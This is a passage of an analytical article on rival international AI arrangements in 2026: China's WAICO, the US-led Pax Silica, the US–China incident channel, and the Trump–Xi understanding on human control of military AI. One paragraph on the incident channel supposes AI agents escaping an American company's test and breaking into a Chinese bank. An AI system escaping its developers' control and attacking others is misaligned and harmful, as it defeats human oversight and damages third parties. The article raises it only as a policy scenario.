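The agreement covers only civilian AI, though some members would like to discuss military AI too. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November, an Iranian diplomat urged other governments to take the military use of AI seriously. He said the United States and Israel had used AI in their war against Iran, and blamed this for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Minab. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, Iran also asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models. WAICO could act on this request, but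 its founding text gives it no way to address the complaint about military AI.

It is less clear whether the treaty is in force. According to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026), a Chinese spokesman said in November that China had been the first country to ratify it. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Klerk, gives 26 November both as the date the agreement takes effect and as the date of the decree by which Russia accepted it, so it may have confused the two. Sytnik wrote in the autumn that many founders had not finished ratifying. WAICO has started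 to meet, but Klerk's one ambiguous date is weak evidence that the treaty binds anyone yet.

WAICO's practical value will depend on what China supplies. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. If all the training places went to the other 37 founders, each would get about 135. That could make a real difference to Laos or Togo but hardly any to Brazil. None of this would give a country the computing power it needs to build a frontier model, so WAICO is unlikely to create new competitors.

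### Pax Silica and another kind of level playing field

The United States organises its partners through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, and other countries joined later. The State Department said at the time that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure customers. It also said the initiative was not meant to isolate any country.

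On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that ten participants had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA (2026) describes two areas in which they promise to work together:

- **Sensitive technology** includes AI-related goods, software and knowledge, and the materials and components behind them. The signatories will try to stop theft and smuggling that could endanger national security.
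- **Critical infrastructure** includes the ports, transport, energy, communications and computer networks on which AI supply chains depend.

The declaration also includes the aim of "ensuring a level playing field for innovation and growth", alongside a promise to protect private investment and a call for joint action against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices". In this context, the phrase means fair terms of trade, with companies competing under the same rules. It doesn't imply that countries should have similar amounts of computing power. American officials have used similar language for years about Chinese subsidies. When Iran's delegate asked WAICO for fair access, he wanted almost the opposite, an end to the technology restrictions that Pax Silica's members have promised to enforce better. Both groups can therefore claim to want fairness, even though their aims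 conflict and each makes the other's harder to achieve.

The declaration's ten signatories do not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC. These are two of the places where a common rule on chips would have the most effect. Both already cooperate with American controls in other ways.

Those controls apply to members too. One day after the announcement, the United States released its new chip rule, which also restricts sales to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, although both had just promised to help stop smuggling. That must disappoint any government that joined Pax Silica hoping to buy chips more easily.

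On the same day as the rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming closed groups. Her complaint has some merit, since WAICO is formally open to everyone. However, China gives up little by keeping membership open when its main rivals don't want to join.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founder of WAICO in July. It has long tried to stay on good terms with Russia, China and the West at once, and WAICO's agreement doesn't forbid members from belonging to another group. But according to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries that also join the competing Chinese system could be excluded from the American coalition. The warning is still a draft, so Kazakhstan hasn't broken a rule.

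Its choice shows what such a warning can do. Suppose Kazakhstan values membership of Pax Silica at 6 and of WAICO at 3. Belonging to both is worth 9, and leaving WAICO to please Washington would leave it with 6. If the United States would expel it with probability *q*, staying in both is worth

3 + 6(1 − *q*) = 9 − 6*q*.

This is more than 6 as long as *q* is below one half, so a vague threat may not be enough. A firm rule, which raises *q* to 1, would make Kazakhstan choose the American group. But a country that values WAICO at 6 and Pax Silica at 3 would stay in WAICO however firm the rule. The threat could only push that country out of Pax Silica, and the United States would lose whatever influence it had there.

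Other countries are avoiding a choice between Pax Silica and WAICO. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, is considering an invitation to join WAICO. Bangladesh chose to be an observer. The BRICS group of large emerging economies, which includes both China and India, is split. Seven of its eleven members are founders of WAICO, India and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration instead, and Egypt and Saudi Arabia have joined neither group. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September, they issued a declaration welcoming the Shanghai conference at which China launched WAICO, but did not mention WAICO itself.

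### A telephone line that nobody has used

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In preparatory talks shortly before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents. A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) then announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication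 channel for SI incidents". According to the fact sheet, both sides also agreed to use the American term "super intelligence", although Chinese statements in November still called the technology artificial intelligence.

*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments both confirmed the AI safety channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. This makes the channel the best-documented of their agreements on AI. However, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify a call or what the two sides would tell each other.

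Whether the channel would work depends on those details. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials could see that the attack came from American servers but not whether the US government had ordered it. An early warning from Washington might stop them from retaliating. But American officials would first have to learn of the escape from the company, which might take days to notice it, and then admit it to a rival. If the two governments had agreed to report only incidents that kill people, Washington would not give this warning. If they had agreed to report every intrusion by an AI agent, each would constantly reveal its own companies' weaknesses and would probably stop reporting.

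China would also have to believe what it heard, because a government that had ordered the attack could use the same line to call it an accident.

Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963 and first used in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The United States and China have a less encouraging record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

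According to VOA, the AI mechanism still wasn't operational by mid-November, and communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use talks around the APEC summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI. Warnings are the easier of the two, by Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning, because better tests can help a rival improve its models.

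### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rule. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. China's account is much less specific. The table shows what each side said.

| Who | What should stay under human control | How they presented it |
|---|---|---|
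| Xi, according to Xinhua | AI in general | Something the two countries should work together to ensure |
| Bessent, in one part of his interview | Any military decision that AI makes | An agreement |
| Bessent, in other parts | Major military operations | An agreement |
| Trump, to NBC | He didn't say, but thought some minimal limits would be good | A shared view |

There is no clause on weapons in Xinhua's wording, given in English in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), or in the Chinese embassy's statement in Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* relays more of the Chinese readout, which mentions an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" but not military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military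 understanding in any written statement after the talks.

The accounts are compatible, since Xi's phrase is broad enough to include weapons and leaders often agree privately on more than they publish. But Bessent's version may also be generous, and Xi may have said something general that Trump took to be about war. Trump gave that reading some support when he was asked what he meant by minimal limits and answered that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

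Bessent's two versions of the agreement would permit different weapons. Many warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a sailor would react too slowly. If that counts as a military decision made by AI, the broad version forbids it. The narrow version, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, would allow it because it requires a human only for "major" operations. A general who launches a thousand drones and lets them pick their own targets would break the broad version, but could argue that he had followed the narrow one because a human launched the operation.

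Even a strict rule could leave the human deciding very little. If an AI system proposes 200 targets an hour and one officer must approve each, the officer has 18 seconds per decision and will soon approve whatever the system proposes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He added that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war.

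Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because a missile looks the same whether an officer or a program chose its target, and an army can remove the requirement for human approval by changing its software. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

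If both armies kept to the rule, a machine would be less likely to start a war by mistake, but the rule would not address the fear that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence. A president who used AI to find all of an enemy's submarines and then personally ordered a first strike would still be following it, because a human would be in charge. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons has the same limit, but it covers a single clear decision and both governments wrote it down, while the Shenzhen version is wider and much vaguer.

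Neither side presented it as an end to the race. Bessent said that the two countries would keep competing and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two presidents took opposite positions on international rules at the APEC summit. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but told Fox News that he and Xi would work on reasonable rules for safety. He may prefer a deal between two leaders to an organisation in which the United States can be outvoted.

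He also wanted talks with China and Russia about limiting nuclear weapons, and met Xi and Vladimir Putin together in Shenzhen. He said afterwards that Xi liked the idea but that it was very hard for any country to offer to give up half its warheads. An agreement to limit AI would face the same reluctance and be harder to check.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the United States was cutting back the G20's agenda. Any progress on AI there therefore seemed more likely to come from the two leaders than from the group. They also had more urgent business, since China had threatened countermeasures against the chip rule and the two countries' trade truce would need renewing by 10 January 2027.

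### Do rival groups harden the contest?

These events could mean that the world is splitting into two camps. WAICO has no G7 members, and Pax Silica excludes China. Xi opened the Shanghai conference by warning against "overstretching the national security concept", according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. Four months later, Pax Silica's members promised to protect more technology on national security grounds. If Washington turns its draft warning into a rule, countries between the two camps will have to choose one. Each camp might then develop its own standards and tests and distrust the other's results.

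The other, less alarming reading is that poorer countries get training and a say in standards, America's partners get more secure supply chains, and the two powers deal with the most serious dangers between themselves. The Business Times sees the September dialogue as a pragmatic attempt to set limits on the technology war, and thinks WAICO can shape how countries use AI without any authority over them. On this view, it doesn't matter much that WAICO leaves out the United States and doesn't cover weapons, because nobody needs it to prevent a war.

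In trade, the evidence favours the first reading. The San Francisco Declaration, the chip rule and China's threat of countermeasures came within a few days of one another. But the camps are still loosely defined, since Kazakhstan belongs to both and Singapore may do the same. Most of the countries under pressure to choose between them have no frontier project, so a split among these countries would harm their development more than the nuclear balance.

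The calmer reading depends on Washington and Beijing managing the danger, which is its least supported assumption. In September they promised a channel for incidents that wasn't working two months later, and in November they reached an understanding that only one of them has described. These are early steps, and it would be unfair to expect a finished system within three months, but the evidence that the two governments are managing the risks consists mostly of their stated intentions.

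The groups could also help or hinder a later agreement to limit AI development. Inspectors would need records of where advanced chips are, and Pax Silica's members may create some of those records because they have already promised to cooperate against smuggling. China is unlikely to accept the records as neutral if they were first created to keep chips away from it. China would trust WAICO's definitions of an AI incident or a safety test more readily than American ones, but the United States may not accept them because it has no part in writing them.

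WAICO, a treaty organisation with a headquarters, and Pax Silica, a declaration that ten governments have signed, can outlast the people who created them. The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi rely heavily on the two men. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump as telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office, and his successor will inherit no written text on military AI that China has accepted.
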